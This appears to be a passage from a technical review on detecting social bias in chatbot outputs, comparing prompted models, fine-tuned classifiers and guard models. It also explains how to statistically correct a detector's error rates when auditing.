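The general models wrongly flagged between 11% and 13% of safe responses, so where harmful outputs are rare, most of their flags would be false alarms. Raising the threshold, the usual remedy, worked badly for models that reason first. Their scores came from the probabilities of the verdict words, as in self-diagnosis, and most were close to 0 or 1, probably because the verdict is already clear from the written reasoning. A wrong flag then scores about as high as a correct one, so a threshold strict enough to remove wrong flags also removes many correct ones.

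Lowering the reasoning setting sometimes made the scores more useful. It raised the share of harmful responses that Qwen3.8-27B caught at the 5% limit from 39.5% to 57.2%, but reduced GLM-5.3-Flash's share from 48.3% to 39.6%.

Iris Content Guard had some advantages in this comparison because its developers also built the test and wrote the policy. The gap was much smaller for users' requests, where its F1 was 0.888 and DeepSeek's was 0.885. On responses with hate or harassment, Iris caught 56 of 59 at the 5% limit, while the best of the other models caught 48. Its success doesn't show that people must label the training data, since a panel of language models had applied the policy to about 60,000 training records. On a sample of responses, the panel's labels matched the majority view of three people 83% of the time.

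### Irrelevant features of the text

A model's verdict can also depend on irrelevant features, such as the length of a text or how confident it sounds. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which a model picks the better of two answers. Error rates may be different when a model judges a single text for bias.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such influences. They took pairs of answers that a judge had ranked correctly, introduced an irrelevant difference and counted how many verdicts became wrong. When the worse answer was longer, GPT-3.5 changed 66% of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 31% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11%. Across all 12 influences, the figures were 35%, 12% and 10%.

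Models that reason before answering were generally less affected, though Kimi-K2-Instruct, a general model that doesn't, did about as well as o4-mini. Ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes, since after the differences were added, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct.

Zhou and colleagues added a statement of the writer's identity, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", to the start of the better answer. This changed 19% of o4-mini's correct verdicts for gender and 26% for race. The changes may reflect prejudice, but the model may instead have marked the answer down for opening with something irrelevant.

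Newer models still have trouble with false authority. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the correct ones plain. They also tried two remedies. One was to warn the judge about this influence in advance, and the other was to have it review its first verdict. The figures show how often each model picked the correct answer:

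| Model | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning gave the models no new facts, so its effect suggests that the citations caused many of the errors, though the models may have got some of these questions wrong without the citations. Having the model review its verdict helped less than the warning. Yin and colleagues found that the model often identified a citation as false in its review but still upheld its first verdict. For other influences, such as length, a review usually worked better than a warning.

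If bias detectors have the same weakness, they may miss a stereotype in a chatbot's polished answer that they would catch in a blunt Reddit comment. An auditor can check for this by adding padding or a false citation to outputs with known labels and counting how many verdicts change. The check is especially important when comparing two chatbots with different styles, because a detector that misses more bias in long, confident answers could make the wordier chatbot look less biased.

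## The three approaches compared on the same data

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on how difficult the test texts are and how many of them are biased. Majumdar and colleagues ran all three approaches on one collection of 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets, with labels for nine characteristics. They took classifier training data and prompt examples from 53% of the texts and tested on the rest.

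### Small classifiers against large prompted models

Majumdar and colleagues prompted five models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and trained six kinds of classifier with at most 1.5 billion. Every prompt contained their policy on social bias. The table gives results for the prompted model with the highest F1 and for two of the classifiers. Times are medians, in milliseconds:

| Detector | F1 | Unbiased texts flagged | Biased texts missed | Time per text |
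|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, zero-shot | 0.834 | 52.7% | 15.3% | 545 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 0.888 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary loss | 0.908 | 29.9% | 8.2% | 13 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, ordinary loss | 0.927 | 20.3% | 7.5% | 104 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, weighted loss | 0.938 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 |

Even when trained with the ordinary loss, both classifiers had a higher F1 than any prompted model. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, and the Llama model has 560 times as many. Without examples, Llama's F1 was below 0.85, the score it would get by flagging every text as biased. Adding ten examples to the prompt reduced the number of biased texts it missed by more than two-thirds, but it still flagged over half of the unbiased texts.

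The few-shot prompts also needed many more labels than the ten examples they contained. For each new text, the program searched about 25,000 labelled training texts and picked the ten most similar. When it picked ten at random, Llama's F1 was 0.840, barely above its zero-shot score. Few-shot prompting therefore worked well here only with access to the labels used to train the classifiers. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that accuracy fell little with a pool of 100 labelled posts, perhaps because all their examples came from the same dataset as the new post.

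Llama was worse at naming the target of the bias than at detecting the bias. It named exactly the right characteristics for 28% of biased texts without examples and 65% with ten, compared with 82% for RoBERTa-base. The published scores make sense only if they exclude the unbiased texts. Model size alone did not determine the scores, since GLM-4-9B, a prompted model with nine billion parameters, reached 78% with ten examples. But it also flagged 78% of the unbiased texts as biased.

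The classifiers' miss rates also varied less across the nine characteristics. For Llama-3.1-8B without examples, the highest and lowest miss rates were about 60 percentage points apart. Adding examples reduced this gap to about 26 points, and the best classifiers trained with the weighted loss had a gap of about 20. With every approach, Majumdar and colleagues found bias about nationality and physical appearance harder to detect than most other kinds.

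### What weighting the loss changed

Majumdar and colleagues' weighted loss has one set of weights for rarer characteristics and another for the imbalance between biased and unbiased texts. Macro-F1 here is the average F1 over the nine characteristics:

| Classifier | Biased texts missed, ordinary → weighted | Unbiased texts flagged, ordinary → weighted | Macro-F1, ordinary → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
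| RoBERTa-base | 8.2% → 5.0% | 29.9% → 32.8% | 0.813 → 0.821 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.7% → 3.3% | 22.1% → 32.5% | 0.828 → 0.848 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 7.5% → 4.7% | 20.3% → 22.5% | 0.829 → 0.833 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 8.3% → 4.4% | 22.3% → 25.3% | 0.817 → 0.776 |
| GPT-2-large | 11.0% → 2.9% | 29.5% → 55.0% | 0.783 → 0.801 |
| GPT-2-XL | 10.8% → 3.8% | 25.3% → 42.6% | 0.797 → 0.827 |

With the weights, all six classifiers missed fewer biased texts but flagged more unbiased ones. The gaps in miss rates between characteristics narrowed, though the gaps in false positive rates sometimes widened slightly. DeBERTa-v3-large got worse at identifying the right characteristics, and its macro-F1 fell by more than the choice of test texts could explain.

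False alarms probably rose because a text counts as biased if any of the nine outputs flags it. If the weights make each output slightly more likely to flag its own characteristic, the extra false alarms add up.

Weighting the loss raised F1 for every model, but that result depends on how common bias is in the test. For DeBERTa-v2-XL, it cut the miss rate by 2.8 percentage points and raised the false positive rate by 2.2. In 1,000 texts from this test, about 740 would be biased, and the weighted classifier would catch about 21 more of those and wrongly flag about 6 more unbiased texts. If only 40 of the 1,000 were biased, it would catch about 1 more and wrongly flag about 21 more. Someone searching for rare bias might prefer the unweighted loss.

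The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because Majumdar and colleagues trained the weighted classifiers for six passes through the data and the others for four. They also don't report what happened when they lowered the ordinary classifiers' thresholds, which can have the same effect as a class weight.

### Where the classifiers' lead comes from

The overall scores hide large differences between datasets. This table compares F1 for Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples and DeBERTa-v2-XL with the weighted loss. It leaves out SBIC, CrowS-Pairs and ImplicitHate, whose texts in this collection are all biased, so that a detector could score perfectly on them by flagging everything:

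| Dataset | Texts | Llama | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Social media posts | 0.915 | 0.912 |
| ToxiGen | Sentences written by GPT-3 | 0.822 | 0.828 |
| StereoSet | Sentences by crowd workers | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| RedditBias | Reddit comments | 0.799 | 0.852 |
| BBQ | Templates | 0.737 | 0.947 |
| BEC-Pro | Templates | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| WinoBias, first part | Templates | 0.416 | 0.918 |
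| WinoBias, second part | Templates | 0.496 | 0.990 |
| WinoGender | Templates | 0.633 | 0.899 |
| WinoQueer | Templates | 0.998 | 1.000 |

On HateXplain, ToxiGen and StereoSet, the two models performed about equally well. DeBERTa had a moderate lead on RedditBias and a much larger one on BBQ, WinoBias and WinoGender, three templated datasets that made up 24% of the original collection. Even GPT-2-XL, an old model, got perfect scores on BEC-Pro and WinoQueer, though Llama's score on WinoQueer was nearly perfect too. Removing near-duplicates may not stop a classifier from memorising templates.

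Some labels also follow conventions that are hard to infer from a prompt. One BBQ text describes a Mormon with one long-term partner and an atheist with several wives. It is labeled unbiased because it reverses a stereotype about Mormons. With the roles swapped, it would be labeled biased, even though both versions only report facts about two invented people. A classifier can learn this rule from thousands of labels, but Llama had to infer it from ten examples and a policy that lists "The woman is cooking" as an example of bias.

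The test shows that small classifiers can learn these datasets' labels very well, including the odd ones. It is weaker evidence of which detector would do better on a chatbot's answers, which don't come from templates and have no hidden labelling convention to learn. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise the datasets whose texts are all biased.

The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because they all date from 2024 and were told to give no explanation, so they couldn't reason in writing before answering. Majumdar and colleagues left chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for such reasoning, to future work. A 2026 revision of the paper kept the same main results.

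### Texts aimed at two groups at once

Prompted models did better on one test. Majumdar and colleagues compared the miss rate for texts that target two characteristics with the miss rates for texts that target only one of them. The table gives the larger of the two differences, in percentage points:

| Detector | Gender and sexual orientation | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, zero-shot | 74 | 26 |
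| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 16 | 9 |
| RoBERTa-large, weighted loss | 44 | 37 |

With ten examples, Llama detected attacks on two groups almost as well as attacks on one, while RoBERTa-large missed far more of the attacks on two groups. DeBERTa-v2-XL's gap for gender and sexual orientation was about 28 points, smaller than RoBERTa-large's but larger than Llama's.

Such texts are a small minority of the collection, so the classifiers were trained on few of them. Each classifier output also learns to detect its own characteristic separately. A gender output trained mostly on jokes about women may not flag a joke about Black women, where much of the wording concerns race. The examples probably helped Llama because a search for similar texts can find others about the same two groups, with both labels.

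These figures are differences in miss rates between groups, so they don't show that Llama found more of these texts overall. A detector that missed half the texts in every group would have no gap. The gaps do suggest that an auditor interested in bias against lesbian women, for example, should test a classifier separately on texts about them.

### BiasGuard: training a model to reason about bias

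The three approaches can be combined. Fan, Chen and Liu (2025), in *BiasGuard*, took a model that reasons in writing and trained it to apply written rules about bias. Under these rules, the model identifies the group in a text, compares what the text says about it with a definition of bias, and decides whether the writer asserts a prejudice, reports it or denies it. The model then applies seven standards, such as whether the text overgeneralises. The last standard is to avoid being overprotective and to treat a text that criticises a prejudice as unbiased.

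Training used labelled texts from RedditBias and ToxiGen and had two stages:

1. A teacher model with 32 billion parameters applied the rules to each text and wrote out its reasoning. The program checked the teacher's verdicts against the labels.
2. A smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to produce similar reasoning and verdicts. This first stage of training was ordinary fine-tuning on four pieces of reasoning per text.
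3. The smaller model then wrote eight responses of its own to each text, with extra randomness to make them differ.
4. The program paired responses that reached the correct verdict with responses that didn't, and trained the model to prefer the correct ones.

The last step is the second stage of training, and uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for teaching language models which of two responses is better. Its loss for a pair of responses is:

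L = −ln σ(β × ln [p(c) / p₀(c)] − β × ln [p(w) / p₀(w)])

Here c is the correct response and w is the wrong one, each including its reasoning. Their probabilities are p(c) and p(w) under the model being trained, and p₀(c) and p₀(w) under the model from the end of the first stage. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the first-stage model.

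At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the correct response and halves that of the wrong one. With β = 1, the expression in brackets is ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39. Applying σ gives 0.80, so the loss falls to 0.22. If both responses became twice as likely, the loss would stay at 0.69, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms.

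A text contributes to this stage only if the model classifies it correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so training concentrates on doubtful cases. The labels cover only the verdict, so a response with bad reasoning still counts as correct if its verdict is right by luck. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing verifies the reasoning.

BiasGuard therefore needs both a labelled dataset and a training objective other than cross-entropy. However, Fan and colleagues used the standard DPO formula, which wasn't designed for bias detection.

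### What the written rules added

Fan and colleagues tested BiasGuard on held-out texts from its two training sources and on three datasets it hadn't trained on. They compared it with existing classifiers and with general models, which they prompted both with and without the written rules. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Detector | ToxiGen | RedditBias | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab |
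|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 90.3 | 53.5 | 41.3 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o with rules | 68.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 59.6 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with rules | 63.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 70.3 | 46.8 | 45.0 | 51.6 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with rules | 70.8 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 93.6 | 68.0 |
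| BiasGuard | 73.2 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 |

(DeepSeek-R1-32B is the teacher model from BiasGuard's training.)

The rules improved all three prompted models on all five datasets. Average accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for GPT-4o, 22 for Llama and 21 for DeepSeek. BiasGuard averaged less than two points higher than GPT-4o with the rules, so writing good rules made far more difference than training a model to apply them.

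The rules must have helped GPT-4o tell biased and unbiased texts apart, at least on Implicit Toxicity, a dataset of harmful texts without obvious abuse. Its misses there fell from 40.8% to 19.4%, and its false alarms hardly changed. If the rules had only made GPT-4o stricter, false alarms would have risen as misses fell. On SBIC, the rules cut its false alarms from 40.4% of all texts to 5.6%, but its misses rose from 1.6% to 13.6%. The false-alarm figures are Fan and colleagues' "over-fairness" scores, which appear to measure the share of all texts that a detector wrongly flagged.

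Some of the benefit may come from analysing the text in steps, which the prompt with the rules also requires. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-32B reasons before answering even without the rules and still gained about as much as Llama. The experiment also doesn't show which of the seven standards mattered.

The BiasGuard paper reports that BiasGuard came first on three of the five datasets. It led clearly on RedditBias and Implicit Toxicity, but on Gab it beat GPT-4o with rules by only 0.3 points. On ToxiGen it scored below the ToxiGen classifier. On SBIC it scored below all three prompted models with rules, including its teacher model, by up to 20 points.

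The SBIC results call for some caution. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of only about 250 texts, which gives BiasGuard's score a margin of error of about five points, too small to explain the gap. DeepSeek's 93.6% accuracy with no false alarms is surprisingly high for a dataset whose labellers often disagreed, so the chosen texts may have been unusually clear.

BiasGuard's advantage was more consistent on the sources it had trained on, ToxiGen and RedditBias, where its average accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4o with rules. On the three unfamiliar datasets, BiasGuard and the three prompted models with rules all averaged between 74.7% and 75.8%. SBIC has the same weight as the other datasets in these averages, which favours the prompted models, but there is still little reason to expect BiasGuard to outperform a well-prompted model on unfamiliar text.

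### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Majumdar and colleagues found that small trained classifiers beat large prompted models, while Fan and colleagues found that classifiers did badly and that written rules made prompted models much better. The main difference is that Majumdar and colleagues tested their classifiers on text from the same sources as the training data, whereas Fan and colleagues tested ready-made classifiers, mostly on unfamiliar text. The ToxiGen classifier fits both findings, with 90.3% accuracy on its own dataset and 41.3% on Implicit Toxicity. Fan and colleagues didn't train an ordinary classifier on the same texts as BiasGuard, so their results can't show how much BiasGuard's reasoning and preference training helped.

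Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, tested both situations in one study of hate speech. They trained detectors on HateXplain, then tested them there and on four other datasets. They compared these with a zero-shot prompt and with a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains a slur and whether the writer endorses the hateful message. The language model answers each question separately, with a few examples to guide it. A decision tree, which is a short series of if-then rules learned from labelled texts, turns the ten answers into a verdict. The figures are AUC:

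| Detector | HateXplain | HateCheck | Stormfront | ETHOS | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on HateXplain | 0.873 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.782 |
| Gemma-3-27B, zero-shot | 0.605 | 0.868 | 0.806 | 0.832 | 0.679 |
| Gemma-3-27B, checklist | 0.837 | 0.922 | 0.881 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Gemma-3-27B, trained on HateXplain | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.823 |

RoBERTa did much better than the zero-shot prompt on HateXplain but much worse on HateCheck, where it was little better than guessing. HateCheck's posts test for particular weaknesses, such as confusing a rebuttal with an attack. Training RoBERTa on a larger dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, raised its AUC on HateCheck only to 0.664.

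The last row shows that trained detectors can sometimes transfer to new datasets. After training on HateXplain, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model beat its zero-shot results on all five datasets. RoBERTa's weakness on unfamiliar text may therefore have more to do with its size and limited pretraining than with training on labels. But size doesn't guarantee transfer, since Mistral-24B's score on HateCheck fell from 0.877 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.524 after training on HateXplain. Girón and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.149 for DeBERTa on HateXplain's own test set, which suggests an error in that run, such as reversed scores.

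The checklist was a good compromise. It was less accurate than the trained Gemma on HateXplain but more accurate on Stormfront and ETHOS. The decision tree receives only ten yes-or-no answers, so it can't learn that a particular name or phrase predicts a label in one dataset, but it can still learn which combinations of answers the labellers counted as hateful. Learning these combinations may also explain why the checklist did so much better than the zero-shot prompt on HateXplain, where the labellers' criteria for hate speech perhaps differed most from those Gemma applied.

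A trained classifier can lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar text and still outperform zero-shot models. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) trained RoBERTa-base with ordinary cross-entropy on about 2,700 sentences from news reports. Its macro-F1 was 0.85 on the same dataset and 0.70 on another. The best zero-shot model scored 0.63 and 0.54, so the classifier's lead shrank from 22 points to 16.

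The second dataset also counts the selective use of facts as bias, which the first does not, so part of the drop comes from the broader definition. The zero-shot baseline was also weak. Fahs and colleagues took older models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used them to test whether "This example is biased" followed from each news sentence. Three of the four did no better than chance. A current language model given written rules would be a much stronger baseline.

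### Comparisons with newer models

The prompted models in the two main studies are now far behind the best available. A stronger model might match the trained classifiers without any labeled data, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning removes differences in size and pretraining. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) does this with a four-billion-parameter model, using the same instructions in the zero-shot prompt as in training. On AMI18, a dataset for detecting misogyny, the model scored 59.8 with the prompt alone and 81.0 after training on a collection of hate speech datasets that included AMI18. It still scored 78.4 when AMI18 was left out of the training data, so most of the gain came from learning related tasks. This is encouraging for auditors who have no labels for a new kind of text. The researchers couldn't write a few-shot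 prompt that did as well as the zero-shot one.

*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) includes a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The task was to judge how a sentence portrays someone's trustworthiness, sociability and competence, traits that are common in stereotypes. With a zero-shot prompt and broad categories, GPT-5.2 was the best model at judging sociability, just ahead of BERTweet, a small encoder that the researchers had fine-tuned, but it did comparatively poorly on competence. Few-shot prompts were consistently worse than zero-shot ones. These results are only a rough guide to bias detection, because judging how a text portrays a person is different from judging whether the text is biased.

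Ovalle and colleagues' trained classifier also beat several general models from 2026, though on a test its own developers built. None of these experiments repeats Majumdar and colleagues' comparison using a leading model that writes out its reasoning and is given rules as detailed as Fan and colleagues'. Such a model would probably make fewer mistakes than Llama-3.1-70B did. It would still have to guess the labelling conventions of datasets such as BBQ, so its scores on them might understate its ability.

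### Cost and speed

RoBERTa-base took 13 milliseconds per text in Majumdar and colleagues' test, and Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples took 591. RoBERTa-base would need about 3.6 hours to process a million texts one at a time, DeBERTa-v2-XL about 29 hours and Llama almost seven days. The times aren't strictly comparable, because the classifiers ran on a single graphics processor and the prompted models ran on an outside service, which adds delays but can also process many texts at once.

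This difference matters for anyone screening the web pages used to train a language model, which was Majumdar and colleagues' main purpose. It matters much less for 10,000 chatbot outputs, which RoBERTa-base could check in about two minutes and Llama in about an hour and 40 minutes. At that scale, collecting labels is likely to cost more than running either detector.

Detectors that write out their reasoning are slower still. Fan and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens per response, while a classifier produces its scores in a single pass. Girón and colleagues' checklist needs ten answers per text, which took 2.7 seconds with Gemma-3-27B on one graphics processor. A version with four billion parameters took 0.19 seconds, but with a decision tree trained on HateXplain, its AUC on HateCheck was 0.864, compared with 0.922 for the larger model.

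Training also takes time, but only once for each definition of bias. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-27B on the 39,568 texts of Measuring Hate Speech took about 35 hours, and answering the checklist for the same texts took about 30. If the labels later change, the classifier needs another 35 hours of training. The checklist's answers stay the same, so the developer only has to retrain the decision tree, which takes negligible time. With a zero-shot prompt, the developer can rewrite the definition without any training, but then has to run the model again on every text.

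## Using a detector to audit a model

The share of a language model's outputs that a detector flags includes the detector's mistakes. An auditor can measure these mistakes, and correct for some of them, by using a sample of hand-labelled outputs.

### Running an audit

An audit of how a chatbot writes about different groups could have five steps:

1. The auditor writes a definition of bias and a set of prompts, ideally in pairs that differ only in the group they name.
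2. The auditor sends each prompt to the chatbot, usually several times, and records the chatbot's version, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation).
3. One detector, with a fixed threshold or a fixed prompt, judges all the outputs.
4. The auditor compares the flagged rates between groups, or between chatbots that received the same prompts.
5. People label a sample of the outputs by hand, and the auditor uses their labels to estimate the detector's errors for each group or chatbot.

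A chatbot may repeat stereotypes when a prompt invites them and almost never otherwise, so a flagged rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts. A difference in flagged rates between groups may also be due to chance. With 1,000 outputs per group and 5% flagged in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, and it is larger if many outputs answer the same prompt.

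The hand-labelled sample can be random, but if bias is rare, it will include too few biased texts for a good estimate of the false negative rate. The auditor can instead sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately. This gives the share of flags that are correct and the share of unflagged outputs that are biased, which combine into an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = flagged share × share of flags that are correct + unflagged share × share of unflagged outputs that are biased

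The labellers should not know the detector's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether models recommend items missing from a catalogue, and its labelling form displayed the model judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases labels towards the judge's answer, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

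The flagged outputs are the biased ones that the detector catches plus the unbiased ones that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = true rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true rate) × FPR

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 outputs are biased, and take the error rates that Majumdar and colleagues measured for two of their detectors:

| | Llama-3.1-70B, zero-shot | DeBERTa-v2-XL, weighted loss |
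|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.527 | 0.225 |
| False negative rate | 0.153 | 0.047 |
| Biased outputs flagged | 42 | 48 |
| Unbiased outputs flagged | 501 | 214 |
| Flagged rate | 54% | 26% |

With a true rate of 5%, one detector would report 54% and the other 26%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges:

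true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

For Llama, this is (0.543 − 0.527) / (1 − 0.527 − 0.153), or 0.016 / 0.320, which is 5%. For DeBERTa, it is 0.036 / 0.728, also 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors raise the measured rate when the true rate is low and reduce it when the true rate is high. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is about 78% for Llama. Few audits will find that much bias, so a detector like Llama will nearly always overstate the bias.

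The auditor has to estimate the error rates from labelled texts, and small mistakes in them matter a great deal. If the auditor put Llama's false positive rate at 0.55 instead of 0.527, the corrected rate would be −2%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this uncertainty into account. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FPR − FNR)

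Here p is the flagged rate among n outputs and t is the corrected rate. The error rates are estimated from m₀ unbiased and m₁ biased texts with human labels. With 10,000 outputs and 200 labelled texts of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points for Llama and 8 for DeBERTa, so neither detector is much use for measuring a rate of 5%. Judging more outputs would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate.

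An auditor who labelled 400 random outputs and counted the biased ones would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. DeBERTa would need a false positive rate of about 2%, instead of 22.5%, to match that with 400 labelled texts. So when bias is rare and the detector raises many false alarms, labelling a few hundred outputs gives a better estimate of the overall rate of bias than correcting the detector's count.

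### When the correction fails

The correction divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags biased and unbiased texts equally often. As this divisor approaches 0, any error in the other figures produces an ever larger error in the corrected rate. Having too few labels can also cause large errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, only three labelled recommendations for a film catalogue were for items outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

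A more common problem is that the detector's error rates were measured on different texts from the ones being judged. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the labelled texts contain a different share of positive cases, so an auditor could collect extra biased texts to measure the false negative rate. But the detector must have the same error rates on the labelled texts as on the texts being judged. Majumdar and colleagues didn't measure their detectors' error rates on chatbot answers, so the 5% in the worked example depends on the assumption that the rates are the same there, which a real auditor would have to check.

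Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can even reverse their ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge exam answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, 1 − FPR − FNR was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. In one case, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In simulations, a large enough difference in 1 − FPR − FNR between the models made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

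Measuring the detector's errors separately for each model avoids this but takes more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately, using 48 labelled texts for each. The interval for the difference between them ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

### Combining a detector with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the hand-labelled sample and uses the detector to improve it. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing number of researchers use it to evaluate AI systems. Fiedler gives the formula for a later version, PPI++, which in an audit would be:

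estimate = biased share of the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in all other outputs − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose an auditor labels 400 random outputs and finds 6% biased. The detector flags 28% of those 400 but only 26% of 10,000 other outputs, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more bias than usual. With λ = 0.17, the estimate falls from 6% to about 5.7%.

The number λ controls how much weight the detector has in the estimate, and PPI++ sets it to make the estimate as precise as possible. For DeBERTa's error rates and a true rate of 5%, the best value is about 0.17, which improves precision about as much as labelling another 57 outputs would. Setting λ to 1, as the original version of PPI does, would nearly double the margin of error. If DeBERTa's false positive rate were 2%, PPI++ would make 400 labels as informative as about 1,100.

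PPI++ also performed better than the older correction in Fiedler's simulations, even when the judge was poor. But it needs a fresh random sample from each model in the audit, and it can't make a bad detector accurate.

### False gaps between groups

Many audits compare groups. If the detector's error rates are the same for both groups, its errors make a real gap look smaller but can't create one, except by chance. If 10% of outputs about one group and 5% of those about another were biased, DeBERTa's errors would reduce the measured gap from 5 percentage points to 3.6, and Llama's would reduce it to 1.6.

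Unequal error rates can create a gap from nothing. Suppose 10% of outputs about each group are biased, and the detector raises no false alarms. It misses 10% of the biased outputs about group A and 40% of those about group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly biased | 10% | 10% |
| Biased outputs missed | 10% | 40% |
| Flagged | 9% | 6% |
| Corrected with each group's own miss rate | 10% | 10% |
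| Corrected with the average miss rate, 25% | 12% | 8% |

In the raw figures, the model appears 50% more likely to write something biased about group A than about the other group. Correcting each group's figure with its own miss rate removes the gap, but correcting both with the average miss rate widens it from three percentage points to four. An accurate overall error rate therefore doesn't prevent a false gap between groups.

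### Stereotypes in model-made labels

Language models treat texts differently depending on which group each text suggests. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, across more than four million yes-or-no judgements.

One experiment tested the models on 211 short biographies, changing only the person's first name in each. It used 200 names and 39 questions, such as whether the person was aggressive. When the name was typical of Black Americans instead of White Americans, 18 of the 19 models answered "yes" to that question more often, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Eighteen models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points across all 19. With Asian names, 17 models rated the person as more intelligent, but 18 rated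 the person as less confident.

Most of these differences are small. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, group and question showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The agreement between models is more striking, although agreement between models trained on similar text isn't independent evidence.

Dialect had much larger effects. Törnberg wrote 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. All 19 models were less likely to call the African American English versions professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. Eighteen models were more likely to call them toxic, by an average of 9 points, and all 19 were more likely to call them angry, by 15 points.

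Toxicity detection is the task closest to bias detection. If a bias detector reacted to dialect as toxicity detectors do, an audit could rate a chatbot as more hostile when it writes in African American English, even if it says the same things. A detector trained on labels from a model with this prejudice could learn it too.

Törnberg warns that comparing a model's labels with human labels on a small sample is unlikely to reveal these effects. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of up to five points, which is larger than most of the name effects. An auditor can look for these effects without human labels by taking real outputs, changing only the names or the dialect, and counting how many of the detector's labels change.

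An audit can miss bias if it tests the wrong question or the wrong cue. When judging whether someone was worth hiring, all 19 models favoured people with Black names over those with White names, by 3 points on average. But they rated the same introduction 31 points lower for hireability when it was in African American English. An auditor who checked only names and hiring would have missed this bias. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models to avoid the kind of name discrimination that people most often test for.

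### Audits with a classifier and a guard model

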